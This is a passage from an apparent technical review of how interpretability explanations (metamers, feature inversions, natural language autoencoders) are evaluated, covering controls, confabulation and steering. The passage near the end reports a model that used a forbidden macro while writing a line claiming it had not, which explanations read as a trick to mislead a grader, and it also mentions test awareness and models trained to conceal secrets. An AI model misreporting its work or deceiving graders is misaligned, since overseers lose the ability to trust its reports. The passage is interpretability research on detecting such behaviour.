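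A low error with convincing samples is the best result, but it tempts evaluators to stop too early. They can check the claims in an NLA text about the passage but not those about the model's plans or suspicions, which can be wrong even when the claims about the passage are right.

### How researchers make metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour to people. Vision researchers call such pairs metamers. For a neural network, a metamer is an input built to give nearly the same activation as a reference input while differing from it in content. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to test whether networks disregard the same differences as people do. They made them as follows:

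1. Run a photograph through the frozen network and record the activation $a$ at the chosen layer.
2. Start a new image from random noise and record its activation $a'$ at the same layer.
3. Compute the relative distance $\|a'-a\|/\|a\|$ and change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat until the two activations match closely.

The search resembles activation maximisation, except that it tries to match a whole activation and uses no image prior. Feather and colleagues deliberately left priors out because a prior makes the result look more natural, which hides how much the network and a person differ in which inputs they treat as the same.

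A metamer had to pass two checks to be accepted. On three measures, its activations had to match the photograph's far better than the activations of two randomly chosen training images match each other. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. Correlations between the matched activations were typically close to 1. Each stage of these networks uses only the output of earlier stages, so a match at one layer carries over to all later layers, but activations in earlier layers can differ.

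People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the latest layers for all ten standard image classifiers in the two main experiments. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers showed no reliable pattern. The classifiers themselves still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. The same happened with two speech recognition networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise to listeners trying to pick out a word.

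Feather and colleagues found that the small differences in how well activations matched did not predict which metamers people could recognise, which is evidence against the obvious explanation, poor optimisation. The result did not depend on training with labels either, since networks trained on unlabelled images produced equally strange metamers at their final layers.

### Whether noise counts as a failed explanation

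Whether a noisy metamer is good evidence depends on the claim being tested. It supports the claim that the classifier represents two inputs alike, and its strange appearance shows how different those inputs can look to a person. But if the claim is that the picture helps a person understand how the classifier handled a photograph, the same metamer fails to support it.

A noisy metamer shows that an image can produce the same activation as a photograph of a dog without any shape that people can see, but this does not mean that the classifier ignores the shape of dogs in photographs. At the matched layer, the network has lost whatever distinguishes the noise from the photograph, but it still has enough information to label both images "dog" and to label a photograph of an empty lawn differently.

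Nobody will give the classifier such noise in practice, so its response to noise may reveal little about how it handles photographs. Feather and colleagues report two results that bear on this objection. First, other networks usually failed to recognise one network's late metamers too, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Second, some changes to the network made its metamers more recognisable. One was adversarial training, in which a program looks for small changes to each training image that would flip the label, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. The search for metamers therefore does not inevitably produce noise, although late metamers from the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

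ResNet50 was among the networks with noisy metamers, so an image can match one of its late activations very closely and still be unrecognisable to people. When a FeatInv picture shows a recognisable dog, the dog appears because MiniSD restricts the output to images that look like photographs, not because a close match requires it. That restriction is reasonable, but any claim that the classifier represents these pictures similarly should be limited to natural-looking pictures. To see how much the restriction contributes, an evaluator can run an unrestricted search at the same layer and compare the results.

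Recognisable metamers don't prove that an explanation is good either. Feather and colleagues point out that a network passing its input on unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers but explain nothing about perception.

### Later attempts to make metamers recognisable

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, matched one image to several networks, switching to the next network every few steps. Late metamers from a single network stayed unrecognisable, but those matched to a group of four convolutional networks showed recognisable objects. Other classifiers recognised the late metamers that succeeded in this way about 42% of the time on average, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments.

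This supports the idea that noise comes from the quirks of individual networks. Matching a picture to four networks is less useful as a fix, because the picture shows what the four have in common, and someone who wants to explain ResNet50 also needs its quirks. The scores also came from other networks, and no humans rated the pictures. Inspecting samples can mislead too, since metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked very natural, but other networks often failed to classify them correctly.

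Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, report a trend that seems to contradict the earlier work. They searched for images that keep the response of one output neuron, such as the one for "cup", while differing as much as possible from a reference image at some earlier stage. They then asked 25 people to sort the results into 12 categories. For a standard ResNet50, the images were easier to recognise when the search maximised this difference at a late layer rather than at a middle layer or in the pixels. For an adversarially trained ResNet50, the order was reversed, although its images were more recognisable overall.

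A metamer has to match thousands of numbers in a layer, whereas Tausani and colleagues preserve one number, and only roughly. In one test, that number fell by about a third on average. Their search also uses an image generator trained on natural pictures, which they suggest pulls the results strongly towards natural images. Their results therefore show that deep layers need not yield noise, but not that closely matching a whole deep layer yields recognisable pictures.

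### False descriptions that reconstruct well

A person looking at an unrecognisable picture can at least tell that something is wrong, but a false NLA text reads as smoothly as a true one. The clearest demonstration is in the same experiments on Qwen2.5-7B that added a sentence about Carthage to every warm-start summary.

In a harder version, the researchers had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Reinforcement learning removed most of these references too. After 100 rounds, 9% of the texts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds only 0.6% did.

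False content was much more persistent. The researchers told Claude to identify the features a model would use to predict the next words, then write something related but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA on these false descriptions and another on normal ones, with the same documents and settings. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split each NLA's texts for 1,000 new passages into claims and score every claim against its passage, with partial credit for claims that were partly right.

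| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false NLA's reconstruction started much worse than the normal NLA's and ended almost as good, while about 99% of its claims remained implausible. The normal NLA's reconstruction also improved, but its plausibility fell by nearly two thirds. FVE alone would have shown steady progress in both.

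In one example, the passage was about strength training and broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". The normal NLA described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment for the elderly, while the false NLA described a book on designing exercise books. Both descriptions correctly reported that the passage ended with "exer", but most of their other details were made up.

The researchers offer two hypotheses, one of which is that a few true fragments carry most of the information. Even when Claude wrote falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. Earlier work had also found that deleting an NLA text's final paragraph, which describes the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. To test this hypothesis, the researchers trained an NLA on the final paragraphs alone. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 rounds, compared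 with 0.70 in 780 rounds for the full texts.

The other hypothesis is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about sport and another about cookery, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the kind of claim. The researchers compare this with subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on numbers generated by another model picks up that model's preference for an animal. They did not test this hypothesis directly, and both hypotheses could be true.

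If true fragments explain the result, the plausibility score probably understates how much correct information the texts contain. A claim that quotes "exer" correctly but misdescribes its role may score close to zero, even though it contains the quotation the reconstructor needs. The texts would then be more informative than 0.7% suggests, but no more trustworthy, because a reader cannot tell which fragments to believe.

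The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used with the same model. A language model did all the judging. The researchers deliberately used the word "plausible" for claims that are true of the passage, such as the claim that a text on greyhounds is about dogs. A plausible claim may still misdescribe what the model computes. An implausible claim could in principle reflect something the model has misread, although this can hardly explain claims that are wrong 99% of the time.

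### Why reconstruction does not require truth

A short derivation shows that the reconstruction loss alone cannot favour true descriptions. Let $V(z\mid h)$ be the probability that the verbalizer writes text $z$ for activation $h$, and let $R(z)$ be the activation that the reconstructor returns. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_h\sum_z V(z\mid h)\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

Now take any one-to-one code $c$ that replaces each text with another, for example by swapping "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur. Build a new verbalizer that writes $c(z)$ whenever the old one would have written $z$, and a new reconstructor $R'(z')=R(c^{-1}(z'))$ that undoes the code before it reads. The new loss is

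$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathbb{E}_h\sum_z V(z\mid h)\,\|h-R(c^{-1}(c(z)))\|^2=\mathcal{L}$$

The decoding reverses the coding, so the loss and the FVE stay exactly the same, even though every correct statement about a dog has become a false statement about a cat. This can happen whenever the two models share a consistent convention, without any intention to deceive.

The derivation shows that such a pair of models could exist, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Real training includes the warm start, the limit on length, and the penalty for drifting from the warm-start style, all of which favour some codes over others. The penalty discourages the swap if the summaries are truthful, and discourages a return to the truth if they are false. This fits the Qwen result, where the warm start largely determined how plausible the texts were but had little effect on reconstruction. However, the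 false NLA was not an exact relabelling of the normal one, because Claude's inventions did not follow a fixed one-to-one code.

### What a frozen checker changes

The argument holds only if the reconstructor can adapt to the code. If the verbalizer writes "cat" for a dog, a frozen reconstructor that learned the ordinary meanings of words elsewhere will return something closer to a cat's activation, and the error will rise. Freezing the pair's own reconstructor at the end of training would not help, because it would already have learned the code.

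FeatInv has a suitable checker in the target classifier, which never adapts to the generated pictures. But even a perfect match to a frozen checker leaves many possible inputs. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for how many. They apply it to networks that process graphs, but it follows from a general rule of linear algebra:

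$$\text{free directions}=d-r$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the input, and $r$ is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input alters the activation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values. ResNet50's last feature map has 100,352, so $r$ cannot be larger than that. This leaves at least 50,176 independent directions in which a small change to the photograph has almost no effect on the feature map. For the 2,048 pooled numbers, the minimum is 148,480. Xu and colleagues note that the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into 0, reduces $r$ further, so the actual figures are probably higher.

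Even more inputs share the same imperfect score. The error is a single number, so fixing it at, say, 0.3 generally removes only one of the 150,528 directions in which an input can vary. Pictures with equal errors can therefore show quite different things, and a search guided only by the error finds the noisy metamers among them.

The formula does not apply directly to texts, because they change in whole words, but different texts can also have nearly equal error scores. Denamganaï's reconstructor could hardly distinguish a correct text from one with a single altered claim. A frozen checker can prevent two models from developing a private code, but it can't penalise a false detail that barely affects its output.

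### Evidence that true claims help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that whether a claim was true was weakly related to how much it helped the reconstruction. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract from its explanations the claims that could be checked against the passage. Then they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

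Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. For one passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular Korean chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such a claim is false but gives the reconstructor information about the subject. The trends were noisy for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

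They also found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. According to figures the Qwen researchers quote, the passage supported 64% of this NLA's claims about themes, 28% about named people, places or things, and 24% about finer details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, but its claims were far more plausible. The evaluations used different judges and passages, so only the broad contrast is informative.

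Repetition is another clue to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that a claim in the text for the last token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the texts for earlier tokens. They used this to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Across five such conversations, the NLA texts repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero. They suspected faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found them.

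The near-zero rate for other languages matters as much as the repetition. Neighbouring activations come from almost the same context and pass through the same verbalizer, so their texts can repeat the same mistake, and ten that agree are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Comparing the repeated claim with claims that should not appear guards against a verbalizer that mentions foreign languages everywhere.

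Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims was substantial but roughly flat during training, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly reward invention. But for Qwen2.5-7B, plausibility fell sharply during training. The target models, the amount of data and the judges all differed, so nobody yet knows which difference explains the contrasting results. Neither result gives reason to expect the texts to become more truthful as FVE rises.

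### Proposed repairs

The simplest idea is to edit the finished texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite NLA texts for coherence, which removed contradictory claims, and the FVE dropped substantially. They expected this because the rewriting also removes information. An evaluator who shows people an edited text should therefore measure the error for that text, not the original.

A more ambitious proposal changes the training reward. An independent researcher first trained an NLA on the open model Qwen 3.6-27B in the usual way, which raised its FVE from 0.185 to 0.413. A language-model judge found no support in the passage for about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations. Yet replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the general topics and style.

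This result may not contradict Anthropic's finding that true claims matter more, because the tests differ. Swapping all the specifics also changes the few correct ones, possibly including a quotation of the last word, and it gives the reconstructor misleading information, which deletion does not. False details can also together carry much of the information because there are so many of them.

The researcher then added a fact-checking score to the reward, defined as the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in the text that also occur in the original passage. A text that mentions Jake and 17 scores 0.5 if only Jake occurs in the passage. Over 800 further training steps, this score rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on passages outside the training data, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language-model judges preferred the new texts about 84% of the time. They had preferred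 the ordinary NLA's texts to those from before reinforcement learning only about 55% of the time, which is compatible with chance.

So false details are not the only way to reach that FVE, at least for the one model tested, and the researcher has yet to publish a full paper. The score also counts only exact matches. An NLA could raise it by mentioning fewer, safer names, and "Jake fired 17 people" would get full marks if the passage said that Jake had turned 17. Most importantly, the score can only be calculated by comparing the explanation with a passage. This shows whether Jake appears in the text, but it can't be used to check whether the model suspects a test or plans a rhyme, which are the kinds of claims people want an NLA for.

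## Checking that the explanation comes from the network

A capable generator can produce a good explanation using little information from the target network. If an NLA's verbalizer extracts only the word "Dallas" from an activation, it could still write that the target network is representing Texas, because it can infer Texas from Dallas on its own.

An evaluator can check whether an explanation comes from the network with a control, which repeats the run with the supposed source removed or swapped. If the score is sound, it should fall. Matching errors and inspections can't show where the content came from, because they assess only the finished explanation.

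### Giving a reader only the input

An input-only baseline replaces the activation with the original input, as Li and colleagues did with their currency questions. If the questions require information that only the activation contains, the score should drop. If the score doesn't drop, the method may still be using information that the network contributed, but these questions can't show whether it is.

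Currency was one of six types of question on which the researchers compared two methods with a text-only reader. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a language model without any extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens into a model that has learned to answer questions about them. These are the shares of correct answers with Llama 3.1 as both the target and the second model:

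| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 31% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 41% | 59% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 28% | 43% |

With Ministral, another open model, the text-only reader averaged 68%, ahead of LIT at 61% and Patchscopes at 27%.

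LIT beat the text-only reader on both athlete questions by statistically significant margins, so Llama's activations may add something about athletes. But an answer counted only if the right word came within the first 20 tokens. This favoured LIT, which had been trained to answer briefly, over the untrained reader, which tended to be wordy. The scoring also favoured Patchscopes, which gave one answer for each layer of the second model and got credit if any of them was right, though it still lost on every question. A fair baseline has the same training, answer length and number of attempts as the method.

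Denamganaï's general rule is that someone who reads activations can outperform someone who reads the transcript only when the transcript does not settle the claim. Evaluators should therefore ask about things like a secret the model has learned to keep, and avoid facts that any reader could look up or infer.

An explanation method can also recover the input from the activation and then describe the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA texts sometimes quote the passage word for word. At under 500 tokens, the texts are too short to copy everything but long enough to copy the sentences just before the activation. The same study compared NLAs with PastLens, a simpler method that trains a model only to write out the tokens that came before the activation. When the researchers trained models from both methods to answer questions about activations, the PastLens models often did about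 as well as the NLA models. On these tests, practice in describing activations gave little advantage over practice in copying text, although the later training may have removed some of the difference.

For pictures, the images that MiniSD made from class names alone serve as the control. A stricter test would give MiniSD a full caption written by an unrelated model and measure how closely the resulting image matches ResNet50's feature map.

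### When the two models know different things

If the target and the verbalizer have learned the same facts, a correct answer could come from either model. To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of and interviews with invented people, so that it learned each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The verbalizer was not trained on any information about these people, so it could answer reliably only by using the target's activations.

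In one version of the data, the facts fitted the names in a stereotyped way. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only reader 36%. LIT's apparent success disappeared when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and it got 3% of the countries right. Its answers fitted the stereotypes better than the shuffled facts, even though the target had learned the shuffled facts. In a last version, both the names and the facts were made up, and both methods scored 0% on all six attributes, although the target had learned these facts too.

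They also reversed the arrangement by training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A faithful method would have found none of these facts in the target. LIT nevertheless answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had been trained on the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so training the target on them made no visible difference.

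Some of this is luck, because each attribute in the enlarged set of made-up people had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes again had many attempts. LIT had only one attempt per question, so its 45% on favourite foods is harder to explain by guessing.

Both methods are older than NLAs, and the models had only 8 billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA has less scope for extra inferences than a model given the whole context, because it receives only a single activation, but so does Patchscopes. An NLA also starts as a copy of its target, so their knowledge overlaps almost completely. This makes it harder to spot when an explanation draws on the NLA's own knowledge instead of the activation.

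In the audit of the misaligned model, the NLA itself may have learned about the planted documents. To test this, an evaluator could run the same NLA on activations from a version of the model that was not trained on those documents. If the explanations still mentioned errors in reward models, that information would be coming from the NLA rather than the activations.

### Swapping the activation

Another control replaces the activation with one from a different input, while keeping the generator, its settings and its starting noise the same. The new explanation should describe the other input, and its score against the original activation should drop to the level of unrelated pairs. If the score barely drops, most of the original score came from the generator's prior.

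Suppose FeatInv's pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.57 to their own feature maps, and pictures made from another photograph of the same breed of dog score 0.50 against those same maps. Only 0.07 of the score then depends on the particular photograph. The gap would have been much wider if the other photographs had shown lorries and teapots, but it would have shown only that pictures made from dog photographs match dog feature maps better than pictures made from photographs of unrelated objects do.

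The choice of rival text mattered just as much in Denamganaï's comparisons. The reconstructor always picked the correct text over texts from other conversations. When the rival differed only in one claim that the conversation did not support, it picked the correct text in 60.2% of 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this may be no better than chance. The texts treated as correct were the NLA's own and could contain mistakes, which may have made the result less clear. On the other hand, the reconstructor's choice was compared with the true activation, which a human reader never sees.

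An evaluator can also change one fact in the input and check whether the explanation changes with it, but it is difficult to change only one thing. Šekrst and Geld raise this problem in discussing signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. These signs were more common in evaluations than in real use, but evaluations also have more artificial prompts and a recognisable format. An activation that recorded only the format would have produced the same pattern. The comparison shows that something in the activation tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

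An evaluator can rule out copying by using an activation that no text produced. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They combined the activations of the three given words into one vector and had an NLA describe it. At the most informative position, the NLA named the missing fourth word in 80–87% of its descriptions.

The NLA might still have produced "queen" by association with "woman" alone, so the researchers also had it describe the third word's activation on its own. In analogies where those descriptions never gave the answer, 77–82% of the descriptions of the combined vector still did. At later positions in the prompt, this result held only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. With the smaller models, the answer there began to depend partly on the third word.

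An even easier test is to give the generator the average activation. The average contains nothing about any particular input, so the resulting image or text shows what the generator tends to produce by default. If an NLA describes the average activation as a formal news report, then a mention of formal news reports in its other explanations is weak evidence about the activations being explained. The average may be unlike any real activation, though, so an odd result doesn't prove that the generator behaves oddly on real ones.

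### Keeping the text and changing the network

If an explanation describes the network and not just the text, it should change when a different network processes the same text. The two networks must differ in a known way, because otherwise an unchanged explanation could mean that they represent the text in the same way.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then applied the verbalizer trained for the original model to each copy, without further training. The three copies of a model received the same chat template and user message, so a verbalizer that merely recovered this text could not have distinguished them.

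The explanations named the copy's own secret word at 14–27% of the positions tested, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizer had never encountered the fine-tuned copies, so it can't have learned in advance which word belonged to which copy. The comparison is most reliable at positions in the shared text, because the copies' own replies could differ in ways that hint at the word.

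The 2.8% is as useful as the higher figures because "moon" and "snow" are common words that might turn up in any text, and without the other copies, nobody would know how often they do.

### What it means when pictures work for several classifiers

Neukirch and colleagues swapped networks differently. They generated pictures from each classifier's feature maps, then ran all three classifiers on them. The table gives the prediction agreement, which compares each classifier's label for a picture with its own label for the original photograph.

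| Feature maps from | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

They interpret this transfer as robustness, but a score that other classifiers can match or beat does not isolate what is specific to ResNet50. SwinV2's 65% was already evidence of this. More strikingly, the bottom row shows that ResNet50 keeps its original label for 77% of the pictures made from SwinV2's features but only 63% of those made from its own.

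On average, classifiers keep their label for 73.3% of the pictures made from their own features and for 72.2% of those made from another classifier's. Each classifier counts equally as source and as judge in both averages, so differences in overall quality cancel out. The remaining difference is about one percentage point, and another training run of FeatInv might well change it. The score therefore mostly measures how recognisable the pictures are to any classifier trained on ImageNet. An exact copy of the photograph would score 100% in every cell, but we would learn nothing from it about any of the three networks.

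Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) also treat transfer between networks as a merit. In *Activation-Deactivation*, they look for the smallest set of pixels from which a classifier still gives an image the same label. If a second classifier gives the same label from those pixels, they take it as a sign that the pixels distinguish the object and are not a shortcut peculiar to one network. But they dismiss one method's high transfer score as a "red herring" because its pixel sets were on average 242% larger than the next largest, so the second classifier was given most of the photograph.

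Feather and colleagues made their late-layer metamers without an image prior. These metamers matched the activations much more closely than FeatInv's pictures do, but they usually failed to transfer. MiniSD, which keeps FeatInv's pictures looking like photographs, therefore probably explains much of why they transfer.

Testing what is specific to ResNet50 requires photographs that the classifiers label differently. Suppose ResNet50 labels a dog "husky" and SwinV2 labels it "wolf". If a picture generated from ResNet50's features reflects how ResNet50 represented the dog, SwinV2 should be more likely to label the picture "husky" than it was to label the photograph that way. Li and colleagues suggest an equivalent test for language models, using inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently.

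### Random weights and altered networks

The best-known control of this kind comes from research on heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation that stays the same when the weights change can't be about what it learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in the whole network at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, Adebayo and colleagues found that popular methods such as guided backpropagation did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a heatmap can still look sensible if it mostly traces outlines in the photograph.

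A failure on this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the outcome depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects. One network had learned to name a shape in the image and another to name a digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its heatmaps highlighted the object relevant to each network's task and differed from those for a random network. If a photograph contains one large object, almost any heatmap will highlight it, so test images should allow different networks to have different correct explanations.

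An evaluator who tests a generative method by randomising the network's weights has to decide whether to retrain the generator. If ResNet50 is given random weights and a new FeatInv model is trained on the resulting feature maps, the new pictures may well still show a dog on a lawn, because random weighted sums can carry a good deal of information about a photograph. This doesn't count against the claim that the activation contains information about the lawn, since it does. But if the claim is about what ResNet50 has learned, only the differences between these pictures and those from the trained network support it.

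A quicker test keeps the old FeatInv model and feeds it the random network's activations. If the pictures stay good, the generator is not using the activations. If they get worse, the test shows only that it uses them in some way, since most generators do badly on inputs unlike their training data.

These controls assume that nobody has tampered with the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) showed that someone can alter a network so that its feature visualisations show patterns unrelated to how it handles ordinary images. A convincing visualisation is therefore weak evidence when the network comes from someone with a reason to hide something. An auditor should then at least check that the network processes the visualisations and ordinary photographs similarly at earlier layers, not just that both activate the same neuron.

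### Rewriting the text

An evaluator can test whether an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code by rewriting each explanation without changing its meaning, passing the new version to the reconstructor and recomputing the FVE. The FVE should hardly change if the plain meaning carries the information, so a large drop suggests a private code.

The type of rewriting determines which codes the test can detect:

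- Paraphrasing disrupts codes that depend on particular words.
- Shuffling the snippets disrupts codes that depend on their order.
- Translation replaces nearly every word at once, but leaves the order of the topics alone.

All three lowered FVE only slightly in the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but condensing each text to two or three sentences lowered it considerably, and this gap may have widened late in training. They don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because a summary leaves out information that the reconstructor could legitimately use. An evaluator could check this by asking people or an independent model which facts the summary omitted, restoring them in new wording and seeing whether FVE recovers.

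A claim can pass the test and still be false. For example, the Portuguese fishing villages that Claude invented for the false warm start would still appear in the explanation after it was paraphrased or translated into French.

Pictures need a similar check, because a classifier can respond to fine patterns that people don't see. The evaluator can shift each generated picture by a few pixels or blur it slightly, then recompute its activation. The matching error should rise about as much as it does for a photograph treated the same way. If it rises far more, the match depended on details too fine for a viewer to notice.

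### Testing the score itself

A control works only if it can change the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks 18 metrics for neuron labels by corrupting the labels. Each test starts from a correct record of which inputs contain the concept that a neuron responds to. The Missing Labels test deletes about half of the positive entries at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test marks random inputs as positive until there are about twice as many positive entries, which imitates a description that is too broad. Either change should lower the score.

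Suppose 10 photographs out of 1,000 show beagles, and a neuron responds to exactly those 10. If only 5 of them are labelled "beagle", precision, the share of labelled photographs that activate the neuron, is still 1. If all 10 are labelled "beagle" and so are 10 random others, recall, the share of activating photographs that have the label, is still 1. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which label and neuron agree, is 99.5% in the first case and 99% in the second. Intersection over union (IoU), the number of photographs with both the label and a response divided by the number with either, drops from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

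The researchers ran the tests on vision and language models in eight settings. The table gives the share of neurons for which the score fell by at least a small amount. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, for both real neurons and simulated ideal ones.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
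| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% |
| MAD | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score and AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The others usually failed because most concepts are rare. Accuracy, for example, depends almost entirely on the many inputs that lack the concept and leave the neuron inactive.

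How the evaluator picks the inputs also matters. Correlation failed the Extra Labels test, at 60%, when half of the inputs came from those that activate the neuron most. Bills and colleagues sampled inputs this way when they tested neuron explanations, so some descriptions that scored highly in such studies may be too broad.

Random label errors are artificial, but the researchers got nearly the same results when they replaced a concept with a real broader category. They also tested the metrics on neurons with known concepts, scoring how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 as the best possible score. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while MAD scored 0.70 and recall 0.67. They describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

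An evaluator can test a grader of NLA texts in the same way, by taking texts whose claims people have checked, deleting half of the true claims from some and adding plausible false claims to others. A grader that gives the texts with added false claims the same marks as the originals will also miss confabulation.

Both of CoSy's scores are among the failures, including its AUC, which is listed here as inverse AUC. The researchers attribute this to the use of generated inputs. The prompt labels the generated pictures, but any control photographs that happen to show the concept remain unlabelled. An evaluator who also labels the control photographs can use correlation or IoU instead.

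## Testing explanations against the network's decisions

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task and told it not to use macros. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA texts described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. A low matching error can't confirm that claim about the model's motive. Even if the activation contains the idea of misleading a grader, the model may have written the line for some other reason.

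Information can be present in an activation without affecting the decision. Later layers may not use it, as with the pasture in the cow photograph, or they may get the same information from another token, so this copy makes no difference. The activation may also record a decision the model has already made. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a sum whose answer is 491 and a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA texts referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked the rest of this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were already active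 while the model was processing the question, and they outweighed the tool's result.

An attribution graph is only a hypothesis until someone changes the internal state it describes and checks the output. Šekrst and Geld take an earlier Anthropic experiment as their standard. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before it answers "Austin". The researchers suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation of the feature would have predicted a different answer. This standard has a weakness, because the features belonged to a substitute model trained to imitate Haiku, while the answer came from Haiku itself.

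### Steering a model with an edited explanation

An NLA makes such interventions easy to set up, because the researcher edits a sentence and doesn't have to find the right feature first. The procedure has four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes a text $z$ for the activation $h$ at a chosen token.
2. The researcher changes the words that matter and leaves the rest alone, which gives $z'$.
3. The reconstructor $R$ turns both texts into activations, and the researcher subtracts one from the other.
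4. The researcher rescales the difference, adds it to $h$ and lets the target model continue.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$\Delta=R(z')-R(z),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0.5, the researcher adds a vector half as long as the activation itself.

The subtraction helps because it cancels any error the reconstructor makes in the same way for both texts, and the original activation stays in place underneath the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation with $R(z')$. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the behaviour. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer.

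The researchers changed the model's planned rhyme in roughly half of their attempts. The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it", and at the line break the NLA texts already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

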